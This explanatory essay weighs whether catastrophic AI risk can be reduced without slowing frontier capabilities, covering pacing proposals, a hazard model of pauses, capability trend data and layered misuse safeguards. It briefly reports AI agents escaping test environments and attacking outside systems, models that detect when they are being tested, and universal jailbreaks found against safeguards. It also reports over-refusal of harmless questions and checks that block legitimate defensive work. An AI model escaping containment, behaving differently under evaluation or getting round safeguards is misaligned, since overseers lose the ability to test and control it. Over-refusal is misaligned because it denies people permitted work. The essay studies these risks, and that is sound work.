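# Can catastrophic AI risk be cut without slowing the growth of frontier capabilities?

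## What is the dispute about?

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree over whether the risk of an AI catastrophe can be cut while developers go on building more capable models as fast as they can. Two imaginary treaties illustrate the disagreement. In the first, two governments promise to warn each other of serious AI incidents, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment and attacking outside computers, but companies in both countries can still train whatever models they like. In the second, the two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than a set amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need). The governments would have to do little under the warning treaty, but under the training treaty each would have to give up something it badly wants, and trust or inspect the other. Supporters of the training treaty think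 it would address dangers that warnings can't.

Both treaties concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, including models that companies use only internally.

### Misuse, loss of control and racing

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and they call a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million lives, or something comparably bad. A cyberattack that shut a country's hospitals for a week would fall far below that threshold, so a measure could prevent many AI incidents and still do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

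Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports that several developers' own tests no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk. Casper and Mindermann think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years.

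Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer stop or reverse. If an agent misbehaves until an engineer shuts it down, that is an incident, but people are still in control. Casper and Mindermann treat today's troubling behaviour, such as models that can detect when someone is testing them, as an early warning sign of loss of control.

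Racing means that companies or states move faster or take less care because rivals threaten to get ahead. It does most of its damage through the other two risks. A company that fears a competitor may release a model before its misuse filters are ready, or give its AI agents more authority than people can supervise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that whoever races accepts some loss of safety in exchange for a competitive advantage. They also describe harms that racing can cause without a malicious user or a disobedient AI. A state that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power from AI has a motive for preventive war, and AI that can locate submarines and missile launchers could destabilize nuclear deterrence.

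### Measures that leave capability alone, and measures that bind it

Capability-neutral measures leave developers free to raise capabilities as fast as they can, while capability-binding measures limit how capable models may become or how fast their capabilities may grow. Most proposals clearly belong to one category.

| Measure | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Tell the other side about serious incidents | Neutral |
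| Misuse filter | Refuse or block dangerous requests | Neutral |
| Shared test | Pass test methods or results to outsiders | Neutral |
| Mandatory test with power to block | Pass before going further | Depends on what a failure stops |
| Compute cap | Keep training below a set size | Binding |
| Pause | Stop work that raises frontier capabilities for a time | Binding |

Mandatory tests are hard to classify. Suppose a law requires a test of whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon. If a developer whose model fails only has to publish the result or add filters to continue, the law is capability-neutral. If the developer has to stop training, the law works as a conditional pause. If the pass mark is so low that no model ever fails, the legal power to block models has no effect.

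A halfway version would let a regulator block a model's release but not its use inside the company. Customers would then get a weaker model while the company's own researchers used the stronger one to build its successor. One leading company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already works in a similar way. The evaluation nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks studying research there for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration METR found came from internal models that Anthropic had not released. A veto over release would have kept such models from malicious customers but would not have slowed the frontier much.

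### Three levers

Joe Carlsmith set out the most useful scheme for sorting these measures in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took it over from him. It starts from two levels. One is a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. The other is its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Safety, on this picture, consists in keeping the frontier inside the range, and there are three ways to work on that:

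- safety progress raises the level of capability that people can handle safely;
- risk evaluation tracks where that level lies and how close the frontier has come to it;
- capability restraint holds the frontier back whenever it would otherwise go past.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is like a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is like a weak flashlight that helps the explorers see it, and capability restraint is like the self-control they need to stand still until the lamp has melted it.

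Filters belong to the first lever, hotlines and shared tests mostly to the second, and caps and pauses to the third. A purely capability-neutral policy can use only the first two, so it works only if those two are enough. If the safe level rises as fast as the frontier, caps and pauses are never needed. If it rises more slowly, filters and tests only delay the point at which the frontier overtakes it, though the delay may be long and valuable.

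The levers also depend on one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that risk evaluation loses much of its value when restraint is impossible, since learning that a system is unsafe helps little if nobody can stop it. They extend the point to AI control, which means techniques for getting useful work out of a model that may not be trustworthy. These techniques work only up to some level of capability, so anyone who relies on them needs a way to stay below that level.

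This seems right about the worst cases but a little too strong about the rest. A developer that gets a bad test result can restrict who uses the model, add monitoring, or redirect its researchers without stopping. It can also choose to stop. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in 2026 after its agents behaved in alarming ways. But a voluntary pause still restrains capabilities, so the example supports their main claim that somebody has to be able and willing to stop.

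Carlsmith calls his scheme a toy model and lists what it leaves out. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of probability rather than a sharp line. He built the model for loss of control, though he thinks it extends to other dangers that grow with capability, such as misuse. The most important complication for this question is that many developers each have their own frontier and safety range, so one company's caution does not make the world safe if a careless company is close behind in capability.

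### How fast the frontier is moving

The best-known measure of how fast frontier capabilities are growing is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model should complete half the time. It does not mean that the model can work unattended for that long. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold each year. By 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

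The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that it does not depend on one set of tasks. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The three companies' top listed models were within three points of each other. A developer with a long lead can give up some of it to be more cautious, but none of these three has much of a lead.

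Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate covers only Anthropic and uses the company's own variant of the Epoch index.

The estimated growth rate of the time horizon is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's estimates of how long humans take on each task and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The analyst also found that a systematic error in those human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the estimated doubling time, which fell from 165 days to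 131 when METR switched to a larger task suite.

It is harder to say what a doubling means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Data from inside companies also show progress, but it is less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. At that rate, the agents' 50% horizon (the length of task they complete half the time) on OpenAI's everyday research would be around a few hours, far below the 16-hour limit of METR's chart. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important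 Charts in AI are Wrong* that data of this kind prove the famous charts badly overstate both present ability and its growth.

He has a point about messy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tried to address this in November with METR's newest round of tests, which includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), capabilities on tasks that a computer can check kept growing exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Still, a success rate that doubles in seven months is rising quickly compared with the time it takes to pass laws, let alone agree on treaties.

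### Four answers

People who accept that the risks are real still want very different things.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that safety researchers need to study the newest models, that the benefits of AI should come sooner, and that a country that slows down lets a rival take the lead.

Advocates of conditional pacing want developers to slow down when safety work falls behind and speed up again when it catches up. The best-known call for pacing came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026. The Indian Express counted the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among his supporters.

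Supporters of a long, negotiated slowdown want the leading states to slow AI development together, for years if necessary, because a country that slows down alone gains only the time it takes others to catch up.

Advocates of a halt want frontier AI development to stop worldwide. According to Carlsmith, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would follow a global pause with an effort to enhance human intelligence, then leave the problem of aligning AI to the enhanced humans.

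### Why it matters between the United States and China

A government can order its own companies to stop. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in a later essay on capability restraint that no body has the same authority over states. Any restraint that binds both American and Chinese developers has to come from agreement or from pressure that one side puts on the other.

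Measures that don't affect capabilities are much easier to agree on. Casper and Mindermann describe "areas of mutual interest", in which rivals can share research with little or no competitive disadvantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share aircraft safety information. Their examples are certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. None of these requires anyone to train a smaller model. People from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University contributed to the document alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity.

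Even the easier option has drawbacks, however. When METR wrote up its work at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic had invited METR in, whereas two governments that regard each other as strategic rivals will presumably hold back more.

Capability-binding measures also need a metric that both parties accept, and none exists yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The company hopes it can help lay a basis for "future pacing efforts". The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity captures only the first stage of training and that scores from different model families are hard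 to compare.

Limiting capability growth could also do harm. Carlsmith supports building the capacity to slow down, but he worries that an international regime could concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, or let unused advances accumulate and then be put to use all at once.

Much of the diplomacy therefore depends on how much risk the easy measures can remove. If hotlines, filters and shared tests can remove most of it, Washington and Beijing could get most of the safety without settling who leads in AI. Otherwise, they might sign every easy agreement and still leave most of the risk in place.

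## Does a slower frontier mean less risk, even in theory?

Filters, hotlines and shared tests may leave much of the risk in place, and slowing the frontier could either reduce or increase what remains. Delay gives safety researchers more time before stronger models arrive, but it also leaves more time for existing models to cause a disaster. A little mathematics shows what determines which effect is larger.

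### Danger per month and danger per step

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished two kinds of risk. State hazard comes from being in a certain situation, so it builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Step hazard comes from making a transition, and it depends on how far one goes rather than how long one takes. (The philosopher Toby Ord calls it transition risk, as Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*.)

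For AI, state hazard comes from existing models. One of them might escape its developers' control in any given month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares the two risks to the dangers of climbing a high mountain. Every day in the thin air near the summit is dangerous, and so is every stretch of rock, because the climber might fall. A slow climber spends more days in thin air and still has to climb the same rock.

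Suppose a company's current model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month (the state hazard), and moving to the next model carries a 1% chance however long the company waits (the step hazard). If the company moves after six months, the state hazard adds up to about 0.6%, for a total risk of about 1.6%. If it waits a year, the state hazard doubles to about 1.2%, and the total risk rises to about 2.2%.

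In their working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also distinguish risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. If these are the only risks, anyone who intends to reach the same level of technology eventually has no reason to go slowly. Gan proves a version of this for AI, showing that if safety research achieves nothing, a constant limit on the share of compute that goes into capability research raises the total risk.

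The case for slowing down therefore needs something that improves while the frontier waits. In Carlsmith's scheme, the safety range has to rise.

### The formula

Gan models the stretch of AI development between two milestones that he borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It starts with the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He calls this stretch the takeoff period. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, so misuse does not enter into it. At any moment, the danger per month is:

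hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The terms mean the following:

- F is the capability of the frontier, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period.
- h(F) is state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability F. It rises steeply as F rises.
- k(F) is step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the speed of progress turns it into a danger per month.
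- S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning everything researchers have learned about aligning models, seeing inside them and testing them. The factor e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains once they apply it. With S at 0, all of it remains. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves it.

The total hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When H is small, the probability is nearly equal to it. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. As H grows, the probability levels off near 100%, because a catastrophe that ends human control can happen only once.

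If a developer moves at half speed, monthly step hazard halves but lasts twice as many months, so the total is unchanged. Total state hazard increases over the longer period. Slowing down reduces risk only through S. In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge grows with calendar time, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each level of capability, which reduces every later danger.

Much of the argument depends on that last step, where Gan assumes that knowledge gained on today's models protects people from future models and reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. If a method for aligning weak models fails on strong ones, S is smaller than it looks.

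### One pause, worked through

At full speed, Gan's takeoff period lasts 18 months and H comes to 1.386. Since e^(−1.386) is 0.25, the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

Now suppose the developer pauses at the Automated Coder for 12 months while its safety research continues at the usual pace, adding 0.086 to S each month. Over the year, S grows by 1.03. When development resumes along the old path, every later hazard is e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36 times what it would have been, so the 1.386 falls to 0.493.

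The pause still carries risk because the Automated Coder already exists. Its state hazard, which starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge accumulates, adds 0.018 over the year. The new total hazard is 0.511, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

If safety research yields nothing, the 0.36 drops out of the calculation. The later hazard stays at 1.386, and the pause adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028. The total is 1.414 and the probability is 75.7%, slightly worse than not pausing. Gan does not report this figure, but it follows from his parameters if the full-speed risk stays at 75% even though research no longer works. Both versions of the pause also assume that the developer's stock of compute stays constant during the year, and this assumption affects the result.

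A pause that works removes 35 percentage points of risk, and one that fails adds less than one point. The possible gain looks so much larger than the possible loss because the Automated Coder is nearly harmless in this scenario compared with what comes later. By Gan's formula, the early pause would break even if safety research added only about 0.0017 to S each month, one fiftieth of the rate he uses.

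A lower starting risk does not change the pattern. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reruns the scenario with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed and assumes that the pause cuts total hazard in the same proportion. The pause then lowers the probability to 10%. If the safety research were useless, simple arithmetic again shows that the probability would rise, to about 25.4%.

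### Where the numbers come from

None of these inputs is a measurement. Gan took the most important ones from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post with tentative proposals for regulation. The group judged that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% probability of catastrophe, and that a certain kind of regulation would cut the probability to about 40%.

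Under that regulation, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it, which is different from a 12-month pause. Gan assumed that the regulation would reduce risk as much as a year's pause at the start, then solved for the rate of safety learning at which such a pause would cut risk by 40%, and got 0.086 a month. Because Gan chose the rate to produce the 40% figure, the worked example is not evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk.

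Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. He splits the full-speed danger evenly between state and step hazard, and he puts three quarters of it in the upper half of the capability range. He presents the scenario as an illustration. Both papers are working papers. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, wrote the code for the calibration and simulations, and edited the drafts under his direction. He says he checked all the output. The arithmetic in the example above is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator, and it is correct.

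The 75% figure is at the high end of informed estimates. Gan notes that Greenblatt (2025) also gave 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These estimates measure somewhat different things. Gan's probability is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so it should be higher than an estimate that allows for the possibility of no takeoff.

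The rate of safety learning is even less certain than the starting risk, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan's companion paper shows how much the results depend on this rate. In the table below, the models in every row are equally dangerous before anyone applies safety knowledge, and only the rate of learning differs.

| Safety knowledge added per month | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause at the start |
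|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.086 (Gan's main scenario) | 75% | 40% |
| 0.108 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.129 | 51% | 15% |
| 0.172 | 32% | 6% |

The pause reduces risk by at least 25 points in every row, but the remaining risk varies tenfold. A regulator who knew everything about the model except this one number could be confident that an early pause would help, but would not know whether it would make AI development acceptably safe.

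### When in the climb a pause is worth most

According to Gan, a one-month pause lowers total hazard when its benefit exceeds the hazard of spending that month with the current model. The benefit is the knowledge gained during the month multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, because the knowledge reduces all of it.

At the start of the takeoff period, the benefit of pausing is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the added risk is 0.00235. As takeoff continues, the added risk grows because the models are more dangerous to live with, and the benefit shrinks because there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce. In the main scenario, a month's pause no longer reduces risk on balance from month 15.9 of 18.

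The developer could do better by moving its idle research compute into safety work during the pause. In Gan's scenario, it would then learn 2.16 times as fast. A month's pause would help until month 16.7, and a full year's pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If the developer gave all its compute to customers instead, it would learn at half the usual rate, and pausing would help only until month 14.8.

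These dates leave very little time to wait and see. Capability passes the halfway mark only at month 15.1, because progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. Someone who planned to pause at that point would have less than a month before pausing began to do harm, unless the developer also moved compute into safety.

There is, however, a serious argument for pausing later. Researchers may learn much more about the dangers of a powerful system once they have one to study, and what they learned from weaker systems may no longer apply. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, for many settings of his model.

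Gan tested both ideas with a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety. When he assumed that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb, it was still best to pause at the beginning. When he assumed that half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best start moved to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting was negligible. Waiting clearly helped only when he combined the two assumptions. The best start was then month 9.2, and the pause removed 47.9 points of risk instead of 44.8.

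The difference is three points. Even under the assumptions most favourable to waiting, Gan's results suggest that pausing at some point matters more than picking exactly the right month, provided the pause does not come too late. In that version of the scenario, a pause at month 13.5 still removes 43.2 points. The case for waiting is somewhat better in a slower takeoff. Over 36 months, with both changes in place, the best start is month 26, which gains about six points over pausing at once.

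However, the warning about late pauses comes from Gan's model, in which a developer that pauses keeps its latest AI system, and the danger depends on how capable that system is, not on how widely people use it. Real developers can withdraw a system, restrict it to a few users or go back to an older one. Doing so during a late pause would lower the risk of standing still, and a pause at month 16 or 17 could then be worthwhile.

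### When slowing does nothing, or does harm

Gan's results can be put together as a set of conditions.

| Condition | Effect of slowing on the total risk |
|---|---|
| Safety research works and most of the danger lies ahead | Lowers it |
| Safety research works, but the current model is already very dangerous and little danger lies ahead | Raises it |
| Safety research achieves nothing and all the danger comes from advancing | None |
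| Safety research achieves nothing and existing models are dangerous too | A steady slowdown raises it; an early pause can lower it if compute keeps growing |
| Catching up after a pause makes each step more dangerous | Can cancel the gain or reverse it |

Whether a steady slowdown reduces risk depends on how effective safety research is. If a developer cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 7.7%, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to 30. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 47% if safety research proceeds at Gan's usual rate, but rises to about 80% if safety research is useless.

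Pauses work differently, because the world's stock of chips keeps growing while the developer waits. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so after a year's pause the developer resumes with four times as much. It then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels than it would have without the pause. With no safety learning, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

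This reverses the earlier result, in which a useless pause raised the risk to 76%. That figure is for a case where compute also stands still. The benefit also depends on when the pause starts. Without safety learning, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

A pause that helps by making later progress faster should not give much comfort, because the result requires step hazard to grow only in proportion to speed, so that moving through a level quickly is no more dangerous in total than moving through it slowly. If danger grows faster than speed, the rapid catch-up could itself add risk, a point Gan credits to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. This is the formal version of Carlsmith's worry about overhang, the buildup of unused advances during a slowdown. The worry seems reasonable, since people who must test a new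 model every week will presumably miss more than people who test one every few months.

Another assumption favours speed. Gan stops counting hazard when the takeoff period ends, on the grounds that a very capable AI still under human control could help keep its successors safe. If so, each month cut from takeoff is one less month of exposure. But if powerful AI remains dangerous afterwards, faster progress only brings people to the most dangerous level sooner, and they remain there. Safety knowledge gained late in takeoff is then worth more, because it keeps protecting people for as long as the danger lasts.

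The model also has a single frontier and a developer that follows the rules. Gan's companion paper adds competing companies and finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

### What delay costs people alive today

The benefits lost to delay matter as well as the probability of catastrophe. If advanced AI would cure diseases and slow ageing, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived to benefit. Gan counts the value of services that customers lose through delay but does not weigh it against the risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on how waiting harms people.

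Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary mortality. He takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting the interests of people who already exist but not those of people who might be born later. From that standpoint, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the best timeline further.

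The arithmetic behind such conclusions is simple. Suppose a woman can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence, 1,400 if it arrives and goes well, and immediate death if it goes badly. Accepting the gamble raises her life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. Bostrom's simplest model has a threshold that high, but the threshold concerns average life expectancy and doesn't imply that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The model leaves out who gains and who loses, and it treats a person's thousandth extra year as being worth as much as the first. His later models allow for some of this.

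Binder reached a similar but milder conclusion in 2021. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole would want. Spreading safety techniques could persuade such people to go ahead, so it might not always reduce the risk.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's premises do not by themselves justify acceleration. Someone who would accept a high risk rather than never build superintelligence could still prefer to build it a year later.

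By a rough calculation, reducing the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point or less would be enough to justify a year's delay. Fewer than 1% of the people now alive will die in the next year, so the delay lowers the average person's chance of living to see the benefits by less than 1% of what it was. Gan's illustrative pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by 35 points. If the risk at full speed were only 5%, the same proportional cut in hazard would still lower it to about 1.9%, a reduction of roughly three points.

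This crude calculation ignores people's quality of life while they wait, and the old and the sick lose far more from a year's delay than the average person does. Still, it suggests that someone who counts only people alive today should welcome a year's pause if safety research works anywhere near as well as Gan assumes. To reject the pause, they would have to believe that a year of safety research achieves very little, that the risk is already tiny, or that the pause would go wrong in practice. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

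For anyone who also cares about future generations, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify waiting, because those generations would lose very little from a year's delay and everything from a permanent catastrophe. Bostrom had planned to analyze this perspective too, but left it out to keep the paper from growing longer, according to a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The same note includes the caveat that any judgment about the best timeline all things considered would have to take such factors into account.

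## How much misuse risk can safeguards remove while models keep improving?

Gan's formula leaves out misuse, which is easier to reduce than loss of control if capabilities keep growing at the same pace. A developer can keep a dangerous ability away from people who would abuse it and still train stronger models. This is the strongest argument against a slowdown, and it holds as long as every model worth misusing has safeguards.

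### From refusals to bans

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how the safeguards fit together. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company released Astra with several layers of protection.

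The first safeguard is training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, describes a test using prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. On the most severe biological prompts, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%. The comparison slightly favors Astra because the prompts came from attacker programs instructed to beat earlier OpenAI models.

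The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read what users ask and what the model answers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower one, which reasons about whether the answer is allowed and blocks it if not. Another classifier monitors patterns of activity inside the model and can pause an answer midway while a further check determines whether it is harmful.

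Account checks target people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several sessions or accounts. If an account looks risky, OpenAI gives it a version of Astra that refuses more requests, and lets its monitoring systems check more of the user's history.

Tiered access exists because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A security engineer often has to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. In April 2026, OpenAI widened its trusted-access scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). For Astra, it started again with a small group of testers, reportedly including the US government (Fortune, 2026), and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's test, Astra produced a finished proof-of-concept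 exploit for 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

The last safeguards are monitoring and bans. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds and can restrict or close them. This matters most in biology, where the company expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps. If so, one leaked answer would do little harm, and a long series of suspicious questions would expose the attacker.

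Anthropic's biological safeguards rely more on switching between models. According to HLTH (2026), when the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said its earlier bioweapons safeguards were no longer sufficient because well-resourced attackers might seek help with very risky research. An older model, Opus 4.8, now answers many of the biology questions sent to Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi called the range of questions that trigger the switch sometimes comically broad. Customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which presumably helps it spot misuse that unfolds slowly.

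None of these layers makes a model less capable, but they can delay its development and interfere with legitimate use. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model. It also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

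### How hard the layers are to beat

A refusal rate of 91.5% offers limited protection because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If a classifier also caught 95% of the attempts that got past the refusals (an invented figure, for illustration), the chance per attempt would drop to about 0.4%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts to about 4%. Each failed attempt also adds to the evidence that a monitoring system can use to flag the account.

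In practice, safeguard layers do not fail independently, since a disguised request that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the classifier. OpenAI trains refusals of dangerous biological requests separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures rarer. A universal jailbreak is a greater worry because it works on many forbidden requests without fresh effort for each, so an attacker who has one no longer has to rely on luck.

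The best outside evidence on universal jailbreaks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported finding them in every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

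Seven hours of a specialist's time is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a trivial one for a state. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and tries to make them hard to find. Its own automated searches found new ones that got Astra to help with exploits, and it then added defences against them. Four private testing firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but they found no universal jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious breach.

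Safeguards do less well when outside testers use their own questions. OpenAI reports that Astra responds safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological prompts in one of its internal tests. When the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the questions SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio notes that the answers that get through vary a good deal in how risky they are, so this does not mean that one dangerous request in six succeeds. But it does show that OpenAI's 99.8% is not a general success rate. Astra also allowed only 95.3% of harmless questions, down from 99% for its predecessor.

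### What an attacker gains without them

Safeguards can only remove as much risk as the unguarded model would have added. One experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), has measured this directly for people with no laboratory training. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory without being taught any techniques. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Together the tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one.

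The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though the difference just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before getting stuck. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

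The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that a real doubling of the odds had only a 36% chance of being statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attack.

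A more important limitation is that participants did most of their work with models that are now well over a year old, because GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. OpenAI has since tested Astra on unpublished problems about hands-on laboratory work. Astra scored 48.4%, compared with 36.4% for a strong human expert (at the 80th percentile). It is unclear how much this would help a beginner, since the models of 2025 also did well on written biology tests, and the trial showed that little of that carried over to the bench.

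Developers' own judgments have since become more worrying. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological danger into two levels. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and said Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". No published experiment tests this claim the way the trial tested novices. The claim is an informed opinion from a company with commercial reasons to play danger down and, as a supporter of regulation, some reason to play it up.

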